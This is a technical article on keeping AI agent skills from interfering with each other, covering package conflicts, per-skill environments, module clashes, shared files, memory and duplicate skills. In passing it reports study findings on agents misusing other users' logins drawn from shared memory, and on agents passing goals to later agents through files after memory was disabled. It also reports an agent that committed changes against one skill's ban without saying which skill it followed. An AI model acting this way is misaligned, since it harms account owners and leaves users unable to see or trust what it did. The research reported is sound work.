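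A container image includes more of the system. Its author chooses a base system, installs P's interpreter, packages and conversion program, and saves the result. Each run can then start from the same files. This helps when a skill needs a particular Linux library or the user has to move the skill between computers. The image still has to match the processor, and someone has to rebuild it to get security fixes.

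People often put the whole agent in a single container, which protects the user's own Python installation but doesn't separate the skills from each other. In *Avoid dependency hell for Claude SKILLs* (2026), the software company Second State points out that when a module is missing, Claude Code runs `pip install` itself, which fills up the user's Python environment and causes version conflicts. The company suggests running Claude Code in a Docker container. But P and Q then share that container, and Q's upgrade still breaks P. Each skill needs its own environment within the container, or its own container.

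Open Data Hub also uses one image for many skills, but installs them while building the image. When Claude Code starts, it reads the skills from a directory that it treats as read-only and does not update. Installing packages at build time and treating them as read-only too would stop an agent from changing versions halfway through a task. P and Q still couldn't share an environment, but the builder could find the conflict before anyone relied on the image.

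### Bundling packages with the skill

A skill can also carry its own copies of the packages it needs. Solace Agent Mesh, which companies use to run agents, does this for Python tools. According to Solace's *Creating Skills*, each tool has its own folder within the skill, and the command that packages the skill installs the tool's dependencies in a subfolder called `python`. When the tool runs, Solace's runtime adds this subfolder to `PYTHONPATH`, a list of extra places where Python looks for modules. Two tools can therefore use different versions of the same package, even within one skill.

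The copies must suit the machine that will run them. Code compiled for an Apple laptop won't work on a Linux server, and code compiled for Python 3.11 may not load in 3.13. Solace's packaging command can query the company's platform for its processor architecture, and the author can set the operating system, architecture and Python version by hand if the platform is unreachable. By default, the command builds for Linux on ARM processors.

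After the upload, the runtime tries to load every tool and marks the skill as failed if any of them doesn't respond correctly. Solace lists a dependency missing from the package among the most common causes. It is much better to find this out at upload than in the middle of a task. The local check, `sam skill validate`, is less reliable because it builds the tool for the author's own machine, so a skill can pass it and still fail on the server.

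`PYTHONPATH` ordinarily adds directories to Python's search path without removing the existing ones. If the author forgot to bundle a package that the server's interpreter already has, the tool may work by accident until somebody changes the server. A virtual environment normally hides the packages of the interpreter it came from, so it would expose the mistake earlier.

### What hosts allow

The user can't choose freely on every host. Anthropic's skills documentation gives different rules for its three main products:

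| Product | Installing packages during use | Network access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Allowed, but Anthropic discourages global installation | The same as the user's other programs |
| claude.ai | Allowed from PyPI and npm | Full, partial or none, depending on settings |
| Claude API | Not possible | None |

Anthropic advises that Claude Code skills install packages only locally, so that they don't interfere with the user's computer. This protects the rest of the machine from the skills but doesn't protect the skills from one another. A virtual environment in the project's folder is local, but if P and Q both install packages there, they still break each other.

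Anthropic tells skill authors to list required packages in SKILL.md and gives `pip install pypdf` as a good example. This is better than assuming the package is already installed, but the command doesn't specify a version. It also installs the package into whichever environment `pip` belongs to at that moment, so an author who copies it declares the dependency without isolating it.

On the API, skills run in a container with a fixed set of libraries. Anthropic starts a new container for each request unless the developer passes the identifier of an earlier one. According to Anthropic, developers can reuse a container and its files for up to 30 days after its creation. A new container starts without files from earlier requests, but it has the same libraries. If those include version 2.1 of `lib`, P cannot install 1.9, so its author would have to adapt the script or bundle a copy of 1.9 that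 works in the container.

Anthropic's *The Complete Guide to Building Skill for Claude* says that a skill works on all three products without changes, "provided the environment supports any dependencies the skill requires". For P, the difficulty is meeting that condition. Before moving a skill to another host, the user should compare its lockfile with the packages available there.

### Disk space and start-up time

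Separate environments can use a lot of disk space. Suppose ten skills each need 300 megabytes of packages, and 250 of those megabytes are the same packages in the same versions for all ten. Ten full copies take up 3,000 megabytes. If the environments share the identical files, they need 250 + 10 × 50 = 750 megabytes.

In general, if *E(i)* is the set of package versions in environment *i* and *s(p)* is the size of package version *p*, the two totals are:

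Full copies = the sum of *s(p)* over every *p* in every *E(i)*

Shared files = the sum of *s(p)* over each distinct *p*, counted once

Sharing saves the most when skills use the same versions, but it saves nothing on `lib` for P and Q because versions 1.9 and 2.1 are different packages on disk. The example's sizes are invented. Kassis and colleagues report neither the disk space nor the build time of their per-skill environments, and Agent Skills describes repeat runs with `uv`'s cache only as "near-instant". Actual disk use depends heavily on the packages, since a small text-processing library may take up less than a megabyte and a machine-learning library for graphics processors several gigabytes.

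Both `uv` and conda can share files between environments through a cache. One method is a hard link, which gives the same data on disk a second name. The link takes up almost no space, but a change made through one name appears under the other. If a script edits a package's file in one skill's environment to fix a bug, it may also change the cached copy and every other environment linked to it. A hostile skill that can write to the cache could deliberately change other skills' environments this way.

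Some file systems offer a safer method called copy-on-write. The environments share data until a program changes a file, and then the system stores the changed parts separately. With symbolic links, which point to another file's location, clearing the cache removes files that the environments need. Copy-on-write is preferable where it is available. Where it isn't, full copies are preferable if users expect anyone to edit packages. Links usually don't work between disks, so a cache on a different drive from the environments saves downloads but not space.

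Disk tools can report misleading sizes here. On Linux, `du -sh` on P's directory alone reports the full size of its hard-linked files. If the user passes P's and Q's directories in one command, `du` counts each shared file once. It generally counts each copy-on-write copy in full, so comparing free space before and after installation gives a better answer.

Most of the delay comes on the first run, when the tool has to choose versions, download packages and sometimes compile them. Later runs only check the cache and start the interpreter, and running an existing virtual environment directly skips the check. A container adds some time, and more on a Mac, where Docker needs a Linux virtual machine. The user can measure these delays by putting `time` before the command and running it twice, once with an empty cache. An extra second hardly matters for a document conversion that takes the model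 a minute to plan, but the delay becomes noticeable when a skill calls a small script hundreds of times.

The first run also needs the network. If the sandbox blocks P from the network, as P's inventory suggests it should, the packages must be downloaded beforehand. `uv run --offline` uses only cached packages, but `uv` normally still needs to write to its cache, and a sandbox that allows writing only in the working directory may block this. A virtual environment the user has already built is simpler here, because P can run from it without writing to it.

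### When skills have to share an environment

Some skills work on the user's own software and need that software's packages. A skill that runs a project's tests, for example, must use the same package versions as the project. In a private environment, the tests might pass with version 2.1 of a package while the project runs on 1.9.

The guide Agentic Software Engineering describes a tool for such cases, `library-skills`. Some Python and JavaScript libraries now include skills that explain how to use them. The tool reads the project's dependency list and checks its installed environment to keep these skills matched to the library versions. The user wants these skills to follow the project's environment, and isolating them would prevent that.

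Other skills have to be used together in one task. The 46 example workflows in the library of Kassis and colleagues list a median of ten skills each. If two of those skills have separate environments, one Python program can't import packages from both, so the agent has to run two programs and pass the data between them in a file.

This usually works for plain formats such as CSV, but one version of a package may not be able to read files written by another. For example, version 3 of Zarr's Python package writes a newer format by default, which version 2 generally can't read. An agent could produce a dataset in one skill's environment and find it unreadable in the next, unless it had set version 3 to write the older format.

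### Solving all the constraints together

The alternative is to collect every skill's requirements and look for one set of packages that satisfies them all. The advantages are that skills can work in the same program, the machine stores one copy of each package, and a security update has to reach only one environment. If the requirements contradict each other, the user finds out at installation.

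Conda can do this for packages that record their limits. For optional dependencies, it also supports run constraints, which let an author specify that a package doesn't need `lib`, but that if `lib` is present, it must be below version 2. If someone wrote small conda packages for P and Q that recorded their requirements, conda would not install them in the same environment and would report the conflict over `lib`.

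Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, applies the idea to skills that depend on other skills. The paper turns the choice of versions into a satisfiability (SAT) problem: given statements that can each be true or false, is there a way to meet all the rules at once? For every version *v* of a skill *s*, the statement *x(s,v)* is true if the installation includes that version. The rules are:

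- The installation includes at most one version of each skill.
- It includes an acceptable version of every skill the user asked for.
- If it includes a skill, it also includes an acceptable version of everything that skill depends on.
- It never includes two versions that their authors have declared incompatible.
- It excludes any version that needs permissions the user's policy forbids.

Bhardwaj's solver chooses versions of skills, not of Python packages, but the same rules can describe `lib`. Let *p* and *q* mean that the installation includes P and Q, and let *l*1.9 mean that it includes version 1.9 of `lib`, and so on. With "¬" for "not" and "∨" for "or", the case becomes:

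p

q

¬p ∨ *l*1.8 ∨ *l*1.9

¬q ∨ *l*2.0 ∨ *l*2.1

at most one of *l*1.8, *l*1.9, *l*2.0 and *l*2.1

Since *p* is true, the third line requires version 1.8 or 1.9. Since *q* is true, the fourth requires 2.0 or 2.1. Meeting both requirements takes two versions, but the last line allows only one. Removing any one of the five lines makes the rest solvable. Separate environments in effect remove the last line, because the one-version limit then applies to each environment separately.

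Bhardwaj proves that the rules have a solution exactly when a permitted installation exists. If the solver finds no solution, changing the order of installation won't help. The solver can extract a set of rules that contradict each other, which Bhardwaj's tool turns into an explanation for the user. For P and Q, a good explanation would name both skills and their limits on `lib`.

Comparing skills two at a time can miss a conflict, which is why a solver is needed. Suppose a package has versions 1, 2 and 3. One skill accepts versions up to 2, another accepts 2 and above, and a third accepts anything except 2. The first and second skills can share version 2, the first and third can share version 1, and the second and third can share version 3, but no version suits all three. If every skill accepted an unbroken range, checking pairs would be enough for a single package. Exclusions and the packages'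 own dependencies make the general problem much harder.

Speed doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle. In Bhardwaj's tests, the median time was 26.7 milliseconds for 1,000 skills on a 12-core Apple computer. The tests used randomly generated dependencies, but real package registries have far more versions and indirect requirements. Still, people routinely use solvers for ordinary packages, and a few seconds at installation would be acceptable.

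A bigger obstacle is that a solver can consider only the version limits it receives, and few public skills declare any. Given P's unversioned install command and Q's limit, a solver would choose 2.1 for both and report success. Separate environments need P's limit too, but a wrong guess there affects only P. In a shared environment, correcting the guess may mean changing the packages of every other skill.

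A solution can also break a skill that was working. Suppose the user has tested P with version 1.9 and then installs a skill that accepts only 1.8. The solver can move P to 1.8 because P's stated limit allows it. If P's author was wrong about 1.8, installing the new skill breaks P even though every declared requirement is satisfied. An exact pin on 1.9 would prevent this, but then the solver could not satisfy both skills. Tighter pins make each skill more reproducible by itself but harder to install with others.

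Separate environments with a shared cache are probably the better default for third-party skills. They keep working when no joint solution exists, and the user can update or delete one skill without solving for the rest. Joint solving is worth the trouble for a smaller group of skills that must run in the same program, especially if one team maintains them and can correct their version limits. A user can also combine the two approaches by solving for such a group, giving it one environment, and leaving P, whose requirements nobody has written down properly, in its own.

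## Separating modules, files and other shared state

Suppose P's author updates the script to work with version 2.1 of `lib`. P and Q can now use the same version of every package, so the user could run both from one environment. They can still break each other if both have a helper file with the same name, if both write to the same output file, or if one leaves a program running that interferes with the other.

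### Two modules with the same name

Scripts often keep common functions in a second file in the same folder. Suppose P and Q each have one called `_common.py` that defines a function `format_date`. P's version puts the day first and Q's puts the month first.

Python keeps loaded modules in a table called `sys.modules`. Python's *The import system* explains that an import checks this table before searching any folder and uses the module listed there if the name matches. If one interpreter runs P and then Q, Q's `import _common` gets the module loaded from P's file. Q's chart then labels 4 March as 04/03, which its American readers take for 3 April. If P's file had no `format_date`, Q would instead stop with an error, which the user would notice.

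This happens when a server, notebook or test runner loads several skills into one interpreter, or when the agent writes a program that imports functions from more than one skill. It doesn't happen when the agent runs each script with its own command, because each command starts a new interpreter. Running each skill from its own virtual environment also prevents it, since the skills then run in separate processes.

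Forty skills in the library of Kassis and colleagues have a file named `scripts/_common.py`. If a test runner loaded two of these skills together, it would silently test the wrong file for the second skill. The maintainers' runner therefore starts a separate process for each skill.

A separate process doesn't help if a file has the same name as one of Python's own modules. Python normally searches the script's folder before the standard library, so a file called `statistics.py` beside `convert.py` can replace the standard `statistics` module for P and every package it loads. The only good remedy is to rename the file. Kassis and colleagues check for such names automatically, and all their skills with scripts pass the check.

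### A namespace for each skill

Starting a process for every call takes time, so some hosts load all their skills into one process and keep their module names separate. *HarnessAPI* (Jose, 2026) describes a Python framework that does this and serves each skill as both a web endpoint and an MCP tool. Every skill must have a `models.py` file that defines `Input` and `Output` classes. If the framework loaded all these files under the name `models`, one skill could get another's definitions. A charting skill might then reject a request because it lacked a field that only document conversion needs.

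HarnessAPI avoids this by creating a package in memory for each skill. For Q, the step amounts to this:

```
package = types.ModuleType("_harness_skills.charts")
package.__path__ = ["skills/charts"]
sys.modules["_harness_skills.charts"] = package
```

The first line creates an empty package, the second gives the folder that holds its modules, and the third adds it to Python's table. HarnessAPI then loads Q's `models.py` into this package and P's into another, so the two modules have different full names. This doesn't protect a plain `import _common`, which still looks for the short name.

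Jose loaded twelve public skill folders into the framework without changing their source. This shows that the method works with existing skills, but not that the skills do not interfere with each other while running. P and Q still use the same copy of `lib`, so if Q changes the library's default font, P's documents change too. They also share environment variables and a working directory, and an interpreter crash stops both.

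The source code of AgentSociety, a framework for simulating groups of people with AI agents, gives each script its own module name and normally runs it inside the host's process, so that 50 agents can work at once. If a script defines a function called `entrypoint`, AgentSociety can pass it the path of the agent's workspace. For other scripts, it changes the working directory and environment variables of the whole process, then restores them afterwards. A lock ensures that only one of these scripts runs at a time, but scripts with an `entrypoint` don't wait for the lock. If one of them opens a relative path while the working directory is changed, it could read from another agent's workspace.

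Scripts that run in separate processes each have their own memory, working directory and copy of the environment variables. But they can still read and write the same files, and they compete for the same network ports.

### Environment variables

Suppose the user sets `PYTHONPATH` so that Q can find its helper files. Every Python process that inherits the variable then searches Q's folder. A module there takes precedence over an installed package with the same name, so P can load Q's code even when P runs in its own process and virtual environment.

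To prevent this, the host or a launcher script can use an allowlist to pass on only the environment variables that a skill needs. AgentSociety's allowlist has nine variables, including `PATH`, which tells the system where to find programs. However, the list applies only when AgentSociety starts a separate process. A script that runs inside AgentSociety's own process can still read all the host's variables, including any keys stored in them.

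Codex also lets users limit which environment variables it passes to the programs it launches. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, users can start with no variables or a small core set, then add or exclude names by pattern. An automatic filter can also remove variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. The policy covers every program that Codex launches, so it can't by itself give R a key and withhold it from P, but a separate launcher for each skill can.

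Whether one skill's changes affect the next also depends on the host. In Claude Code, a variable that the agent sets with `export` lasts for only one command, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, which developers can build into their own agents, keeps one shell running between commands, so a variable set for Q is still set when the agent runs P.

### Working directory and output files

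If Q's instructions tell the agent to run `cd charts` and the agent then uses P to convert `report.md`, P may look for it in the `charts` folder. It would then either fail to find the report or convert an old draft with the same name.

In Claude Code's main conversation, a `cd` carries over to later commands if the command succeeds and ends inside an allowed directory. It never carries over in subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code starts for parts of a task. A skill that relies on an earlier `cd` can therefore work in the main conversation and fail in a subagent. Users can turn the carry-over off, but using full paths in commands is safer. In AgentScope, a framework for building agents, skill authors are asked to write paths relative to SKILL.md, and the framework gives the agent the skill's full path when it needs to run a script.

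Output files cause a similar problem. P and Q both write `output.json`, so the second run replaces the first skill's result. An old file can also hide a failure. If P stops before writing anything, the agent may find yesterday's `output.json` and report success. Using a new folder for each run prevents both problems.

A short launcher for P can set the folder, the variables and the interpreter together:

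```
#!/bin/sh
set -e
input=$(realpath "$1")
mkdir -p "$HOME/skill-runs"
run=$(mktemp -d "$HOME/skill-runs/convert.XXXXXX")
mkdir "$run/tmp"
cd "$run"
env -i PATH="$PATH" HOME="$HOME" TMPDIR="$run/tmp" \
  "$HOME/skill-envs/convert-documents/bin/python" \
  "$HOME/skills/convert-documents/scripts/convert.py" "$input"
echo "Results are in $run"
```

The launcher finds the document's full path, creates a uniquely named folder and moves into it. The `env -i` command then starts P with only the three listed variables. R's launcher would add its key to the list.

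Some scripts will need changes before this works. `convert.py` will fail if it looks for `assets/letterhead.docx` in the working directory, so it should find the template relative to its own location. A script that always writes to `/tmp/output.json` will still write there instead of in the new folder. Codex's sandbox may not prevent this, since OpenAI's sample configuration leaves `/tmp` writable. The launcher changes only the defaults, so stopping P from writing elsewhere requires a sandbox.

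Folders can also clash when two skills have the same name. AgentScope puts each downloaded skill in a directory named after its source and the skill. If two sources have the same name, it adds a number to the second.

### Settings files

Many programs keep their settings in a file in the user's home folder, outside any virtual environment. Suppose `lib` reads its default page size from such a file. If Q's instructions tell the agent to set a wide format there for charts, P's letters will also come out in that format.

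The best remedy is to give each skill its own settings file and pass the file's path to the program. If the program has no such option, the launcher can set `HOME` to a separate folder for that skill. This affects more than the settings file, so the program may no longer find the user's logins and caches.

Skills can also share the settings of the agent's host. Anthropic's *claude directory* distinguishes a project's `.claude/` folder from `~/.claude/`, whose configuration applies to all projects. A skill that changes `~/.claude/` can affect the user's work in another project months later. For Codex, OpenAI's *Environment variables* describes `CODEX_HOME`, which sets the folder for configuration, logins, logs, sessions and skills. Someone could use separate folders for private and client work, but the skills within each folder would still share host settings.

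### Ports and programs left running

A port is a number that programs use to reach each other over a network, and normally only one program can listen on a given port at a given address. Suppose P starts a preview server on port 8000 and leaves it running. If Q then tries to start a server on the same port, it fails. The agent may then open the usual address, see P's document and conclude that Q has drawn the wrong thing.

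Anthropic says a background command from Claude Code's main conversation can keep running after the agent's final response. If a command runs past its time limit, two minutes by default, Claude Code usually moves it to the background automatically instead of stopping it. In a local session, there is no further time limit. A slow conversion could therefore still be writing `output.json` while Q is using the file.

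A launcher can get a free port from the operating system, pass the number to the agent and stop the server when the task ends. Claude Code users can see what is still running with the `/tasks` command. If a skill requires port 8000, a container with its own network lets the skill use it without blocking another skill. Separate output folders protect Q from the slow conversion, but the agent still has to wait for P to finish before using P's result.

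### The agent's memory

Some hosts keep notes from earlier sessions and add the relevant ones to later conversations. While repairing an old copy of P, the agent might record that `lib` must stay below version 2. If it retrieves that note while working on Q, it may downgrade Q's copy of `lib`, even though Q has its own environment.

Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, studied a similar problem between users. They put 763 past logins from 99 simulated users into a shared memory. In the main setup, the search returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that a task required. Other ways of writing and searching the stored notes gave rates from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only a separate store for each user eliminated the problem.

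The agents rarely used these logins. In the main setup, DeepSeek never used another person's account in 60 runs. But when the researchers replaced the user's own login with someone else's and presented it as the user's record, each of the seven models used the wrong account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed something in it in 4 to 15 runs. When the correct login was also present, misuse almost disappeared in the two models tested.

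Naming the owner in each note reduced misuse from 92 cases to 1 across 305 pairs of runs that differed only in this respect. Labels naming the wrong owner brought back much of the misuse. Labels also reduced task completion slightly when the memory contained only correct logins, by three to five tasks per model.

The experiment didn't test skills, and advice about a library is less clear-cut than a password. Still, labels are easy to add, and a note such as "for P, version 1.9 of `lib` works" is much less likely to mislead an agent working on Q. The host should add the skill's name and source, because it records which skill the agent loaded.

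Hosts can also keep separate memory for each skill or agent. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes an agent that creates and improves its own skills and keeps a separate memory file for each one. In the design of *AgentKernel* (2026), each agent's memory is private unless someone authorises sharing, for instance within a workspace for one task. With both methods, information can still pass through ordinary files. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers disabled the memory system, some agents passed their goals to later agents through shared files. Li and colleagues point out that malicious skills can also alter memory and settings.

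### Passing results between skills

Skills often have to work together, so complete separation would make them useless for many tasks. Suppose skill Q draws a chart and skill P puts it into a report. If they share a workspace, P can open `chart.png` as soon as Q saves it, without copying it first. But P can also open an old chart by mistake, and a third skill can overwrite the new one.

In a workspace with *n* skills, each can affect the files of the *n* − 1 others, which gives *n*(*n* − 1) possible interactions. A typical workflow in the library of Kassis and colleagues has ten skills, and therefore 90 possible interactions. If each skill passes a file only to the next, there are 9 hand-overs to check. Most of the 90 interactions will never cause trouble, but a user who finds a damaged file may have to consider all of them.

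In *MUSE-Autoskill*, the agent explicitly uploads files to an `inputs` folder in a sandbox, runs the script and downloads what it needs from `outputs`. For P and Q, the agent would copy `chart.png` from Q's run folder and give P the path of the copy, so that P reads the intended chart even if Q runs again. Copying a very large dataset would be wasteful, so it makes more sense to give the second skill read-only access to the original.

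*Where Natural Language Ends in Agents* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its system, MetaSkill, represents a task as a graph in which each step uses a skill. MetaSkill passes each step's text result by name to the steps that need it, but leaves generated files in a common workspace. This determines the order of the steps and which text each one receives. Two parallel steps could apparently still choose the same filename, so the files need unique names or separate folders.

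A correct filename doesn't guarantee that the receiving skill can use the contents. Q might rename a column in its data file and break a skill that reads the old name. Destefanis recommends keeping such dependencies few and explicit. *AgentCo-op* (2026) goes further by giving skills typed inputs and outputs, which its system enforces when it builds a workflow. For a chart, the output type could specify a PNG image with a minimum width. That would catch the wrong kind of file, but not a chart that shows the wrong month's sales.

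Sometimes two skills should share a file. *Skilldex* (2026), which describes a package manager for skills, gives the example of one skill that writes descriptions of software changes and another that sorts them into release notes. Both read the same list of categories, so they use the same terms. *Skilldex* says this guarantees that the second skill can read what the first writes, which seems too strong, since a model may still make a mistake. A shared list is still better than two copies that diverge. The user has to install and update both skills and the list together, because copying only one skill's folder would leave out the list.

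### How long to keep a skill's state

Using a new folder for every run makes failures easier to reproduce, but a skill may need to keep some information between runs, such as a downloaded model, a user's preferences or a record of unfinished work.

AgentScope can save a snapshot of the whole workspace and restore it for a later call, which avoids reinstalling packages and rebuilding files. But restoring the snapshot brings back harmful leftovers along with useful ones, including Q's old `output.json`. *MUSE-Autoskill* destroys its sandbox at the end of a session, or earlier if the agent closes it. Two skills that use the same sandbox within that session can still find each other's files.

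Hosts also differ in which files they keep between sessions. A developer on DEV Community describes a plugin, an add-on for an agent, that saved the user's current exercise in the home folder. This worked in Claude Code, but Anthropic's Cowork deleted the folder's contents after each session. The plugin gave no error and treated returning users as new. The developer fixed this by having the plugin save to its own folder in Cowork.

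Data stored in a plugin's own folder is lost if an update replaces the folder. Claude Code Digest (2026), an outside summary of Anthropic's documentation, reports that Claude Code has added a separate directory for data that should survive updates. Uninstalling the plugin deletes this directory unless the user chooses to keep it. A similar division would work for skills, with the code in the skill's folder, data needed for later runs in a separate folder, and everything else in a temporary folder created for each run. When P finishes, the agent can move the document to the user's project and delete the temporary folder.

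### The smallest separation for each problem

These remedies differ in cost, and a user can combine them as needed. The table gives the smallest one that prevents each kind of accident:

| Channel | What goes wrong | Smallest sufficient separation |
|---|---|---|
| Module names | A skill runs another skill's helper | A namespace, if the skills import helpers through it; otherwise a separate process |
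| Library settings in memory | One skill changes another's fonts or defaults | A separate process |
| Environment variables | A skill finds the wrong code or receives a key it doesn't need | A separate process with an allowlist for that skill |
| Working directory | A skill can't find a file or opens one with the same name | Full paths, or a fixed directory for each command |
| Temporary and output files | One result replaces another, or an old result hides a failure | A new folder for each run |
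| Settings files | A change for one skill affects another | A settings file for each skill |
| Ports | A server can't start, or the agent opens the wrong page | A free port for each server |
| Background processes | A program changes files after the agent has moved on | A separate output folder, and stopping the program when its task ends |
| Long-term memory | The agent applies one skill's notes to another | Accurate labels for ordinary notes; a separate store if a skill must never see them |
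| Results passed between skills | A skill uses an old or changed file | A named copy, or read-only access to a file that won't change |

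## When two skills' instructions compete for the same job

Suppose P and Q each have their own packages, process and output folder, and neither has failed for weeks. The user then installs a collection of office skills that includes another document converter, P2. P's instructions require the company letterhead on every PDF, but P2's don't. When the user next asks for a report as a PDF, the model may pick P2, and a client would then receive a report with no letterhead.

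Separate packages and processes can't prevent this, because P2's code doesn't access anything that belongs to P. The two skills compete earlier, when the model chooses from a shared list of names and descriptions.

That list leaves out the letterhead rule, which is in the body of P's SKILL.md. *Skill Roulette* (2026) cites a benchmark of 80,000 skills on which search programs picked the right skill 37 to 44 percentage points less often when they couldn't read the bodies.

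### How often two installed skills do the same job

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Skill Too Many*, ran the most detailed study of this problem. They started with 20,947 public GitHub repositories that contained skills in July 2026. They fetched each repository's full file list at a fixed revision and worked out which skills Claude Code would load there, leaving out examples, tests and collections meant only for copying. This left 5,106 installations, each a set of skills available together in one session. Of these, 4,342 had at least two skills.

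A program then matched skills with similar descriptions, which gave 822,109 candidate pairs. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, read a sample of 3,754 pairs and judged that the two skills did the same job in 1,639 of them. From this, the researchers estimate that 23.5% of installed skills are already installed alongside another that does the same job, and that for 63.7% of installed skills, the user could add one by a different author that does the same job.

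Copying a whole collection of skills makes duplicates more likely. In projects that had done this, 37% of the skills had a duplicate, compared with 19% in other projects. The true figures are probably higher, because public repositories rarely show the personal skills and plugins that developers add on their own machines.

Comparing descriptions is an unreliable way to find these duplicates. In each similarity band below 0.9 (where 1 means identical), the judge confirmed only 10% to 37% of the pairs from different projects. Many public skills share a name, but searching for equal names could still miss P and P2, because their names could be quite different.

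### Measuring what the user loses

A test that checks only whether the user got a PDF would pass both P and P2. Many skills don't change the results of such tests even when they work as intended. In *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), giving agents skills raised the average share of checks they passed only from 76.59% to 76.93%, so removing a typical skill would barely change the score.

Yan and colleagues therefore looked at what each skill adds. They define a core function as a requirement that

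- a competent model would usually not meet without the skill,
- appears word for word in the skill's text, and
- leaves something to check, such as a file, a command or a sentence in the reply.

P's letterhead rule would qualify. "Produce a PDF that opens" would not, since any competent model would do that anyway.

GPT-6 Astra extracted these functions before any run and ranked them, with explicit words such as MUST and NEVER near the top. The first three that apply to a task determine the score:

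Fidelity = core functions fulfilled / core functions that apply

If a PDF has the letterhead and the required file name but lacks a required summary, P's fidelity for that run is 2/3. In the experiment, 73% of core functions were exclusive, meaning that the other skill in the pair didn't ask for the same behaviour.

The researchers selected 312 pairs in which the installed skill could run offline and had at least three core functions. For each pair, GPT-6 Astra wrote a small starting project and a request that didn't name a skill. Claude Code then did the task with the installed skill alone, with the similar skill alone, with both, and with the installed skill plus an unrelated one. Other runs changed the order of the list or where the similar skill was installed. The runs used three models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5. Including repeats and a later experiment, the study had 6,368 runs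 and took 542 hours of agent time.

### What a similar skill takes away

Adding a similar skill lowered the share of runs that used the installed skill by 19.9 percentage points, from about 70% to 50%. Adding an unrelated skill lowered it by only 5.9 points, so most of the drop comes from the overlap between the two skills. Task completion rose by 1.9 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.0 to +4.9, so the true change could be zero.

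Fidelity fell by 2.6 points overall and by 5.6 points on exclusive core functions. On functions that both skills asked for, it didn't change.

A loss of 2.6 points is more significant than it sounds because the measure had a narrow range. Agents fulfilled 57.3% of the installed skill's core functions when they had that skill alone, and 46.3% when they had only the similar skill. Replacing the skill therefore lowered the score by 11.0 points on average, and installing the similar skill beside it lowered the score by about a quarter as much.

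Yan and colleagues also divided the runs by the skills the agent had used. They distinguish substitution from interference in a narrow sense, where the agent uses the installed skill but the other one still changes the result:

| Skills used when both were installed | Share of runs | Share of the fidelity loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only the similar skill (substitution) | 12.1% | 36% |
| Neither skill | 38.0% | 45% |
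| The installed skill, alone or with the similar one (possible interference) | 49.9% | 20% |

Substitution lowered fidelity the most per run, by about 8 points. The loss was roughly 3 points for a run that used neither skill and 1 point for a run that used the installed one. The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.

The runs that used neither skill are harder to attribute to the similar skill. Agents ignored the installed skill in 30.3% of runs even when it had no competition. They used neither skill in 36.0% of runs when the second skill was unrelated, and only slightly more often, in 38.0%, when it was similar. Compared with any other extra skill, a similar one mainly adds runs in which agents use it in place of the first. The runs are also grouped by what each agent happened to do, so the table is stronger evidence of where the loss occurred than of why.

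### How a ban on commits disappeared

An average of a few points can hide what happens in a single pair. In one pair, the project had a `checkpoint` skill, which saves a note so a later session can continue the work. The skill forbids any change to the state of git, the system that records a project's versions. With only this skill installed, Haiku 4.5 wrote the note and did not change git's state.

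The researchers then added a similar skill of the same name, in a folder called `checkpoint-2`. Given the same request, Haiku used the new skill and committed the work, recording the changes in the project's history. Its reply didn't identify which skill it had followed. Both runs would have passed a test that checked only whether the task was completed, but the difference would matter a great deal to a team that reviews all its commits or starts automatic jobs from them.

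In the 113 runs with a substitution, the agent named the skill in its final reply only once (0.9%). It never used that reply to tell the user that another suitable skill was available or to ask which to use. Users have to check the record of tool calls to find out which skill ran.

### When two skills have the same name

When skills have exactly the same name, most hosts have rules and don't leave everything to the model, but the rules differ between hosts. Anthropic documents the rules for Claude Code, OpenAI for Codex, and Cloudflare, in *Agent Skills*, for its agent-building toolkit. Yan and colleagues also looked up the rules for two command-line agents, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The package manager in *Skilldex* has its own three levels: global, shared between chosen projects, and project.

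| Where the two skills are | What happens | What it can cost the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, personal and project folders | The personal skill wins | A team can't be sure that its members run the team's version |
| Claude Code, a plugin and another location | Both load, and the plugin's skill gets a prefix | The model may neglect the plugin's skill |
| Gemini CLI and Copilot CLI, personal and project folders | The project's skill wins | Opening a project can replace the user's own skill |
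| Skilldex, different levels | Project beats shared, and shared beats global | The same, across more levels |
| Codex | Both can appear in the list | The user or the model must tell two equal names apart |
| Cloudflare's toolkit | The first source to register the name wins | Changing the order of the sources changes the skill |

According to Yan and colleagues, the Agent Skills guide for host developers calls the project-first rule the universal convention. Claude Code does the opposite. A user who moves the same folders from Gemini CLI to Claude Code can therefore get a different skill under the same name.

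Neither order is safe for everyone. Putting project skills first lets a team enforce its conventions, but a stranger's repository can then override a skill the user trusts, by accident or on purpose. Putting personal skills first protects the user's choice but can carry an outdated copy into every project. Yan and colleagues cite a developer who asked for a project's `self-improvement` skill and instead got a personal fork (a modified copy) with the same name that targeted an unrelated repository. The developer noticed only after reading the output.

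The experiment included 81 pairs of skills with the same name. When the similar skill was in the personal folder, the project's skill disappeared from all 243 lists, and its use fell by 35.0 points. The model still read the hidden skill's files from the project folder in 29.2% of the runs, and Opus 5 did so in 53.1% of its runs. The rule controls the list, but the files remain on disk where an agent can find them.

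A prefix had a much milder effect. When the similar skill came from a plugin, agents used the installed skill in 58.0% of runs and only the plugin's in 2.9%. The study doesn't explain why, though a model may treat the unprefixed name as the default. This suits someone who wants to keep the existing skill, but someone who installed the plugin to replace it should call the new skill by its full name.

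A warning about a duplicate skill helps only if somebody sees it. *Skilldex* describes an installer that warns if the skill is already present at another level, then installs it anyway. Cloudflare's toolkit skips the later duplicate and logs a warning that the person using the finished agent will probably never read.

If a project has one `deploy` skill at its root and another in a subfolder, Claude Code keeps both available and tells the model to use the one whose folder holds the files it is working on. This works for a repository with several applications, where the location of the files determines which skill fits. It would not help the model choose between two converter skills that both apply to any document.

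A skill's name can also determine when it runs. Anthropic says that if a project or personal skill is named `verify` or `simplify`, Claude Code normally tells the model to run it before each commit, except for changes to documentation or tests. Someone who copies a collection of skills into a project should check for these names and the names of built-in commands, which a skill can replace.

### Blocking the wrong skill at its first read

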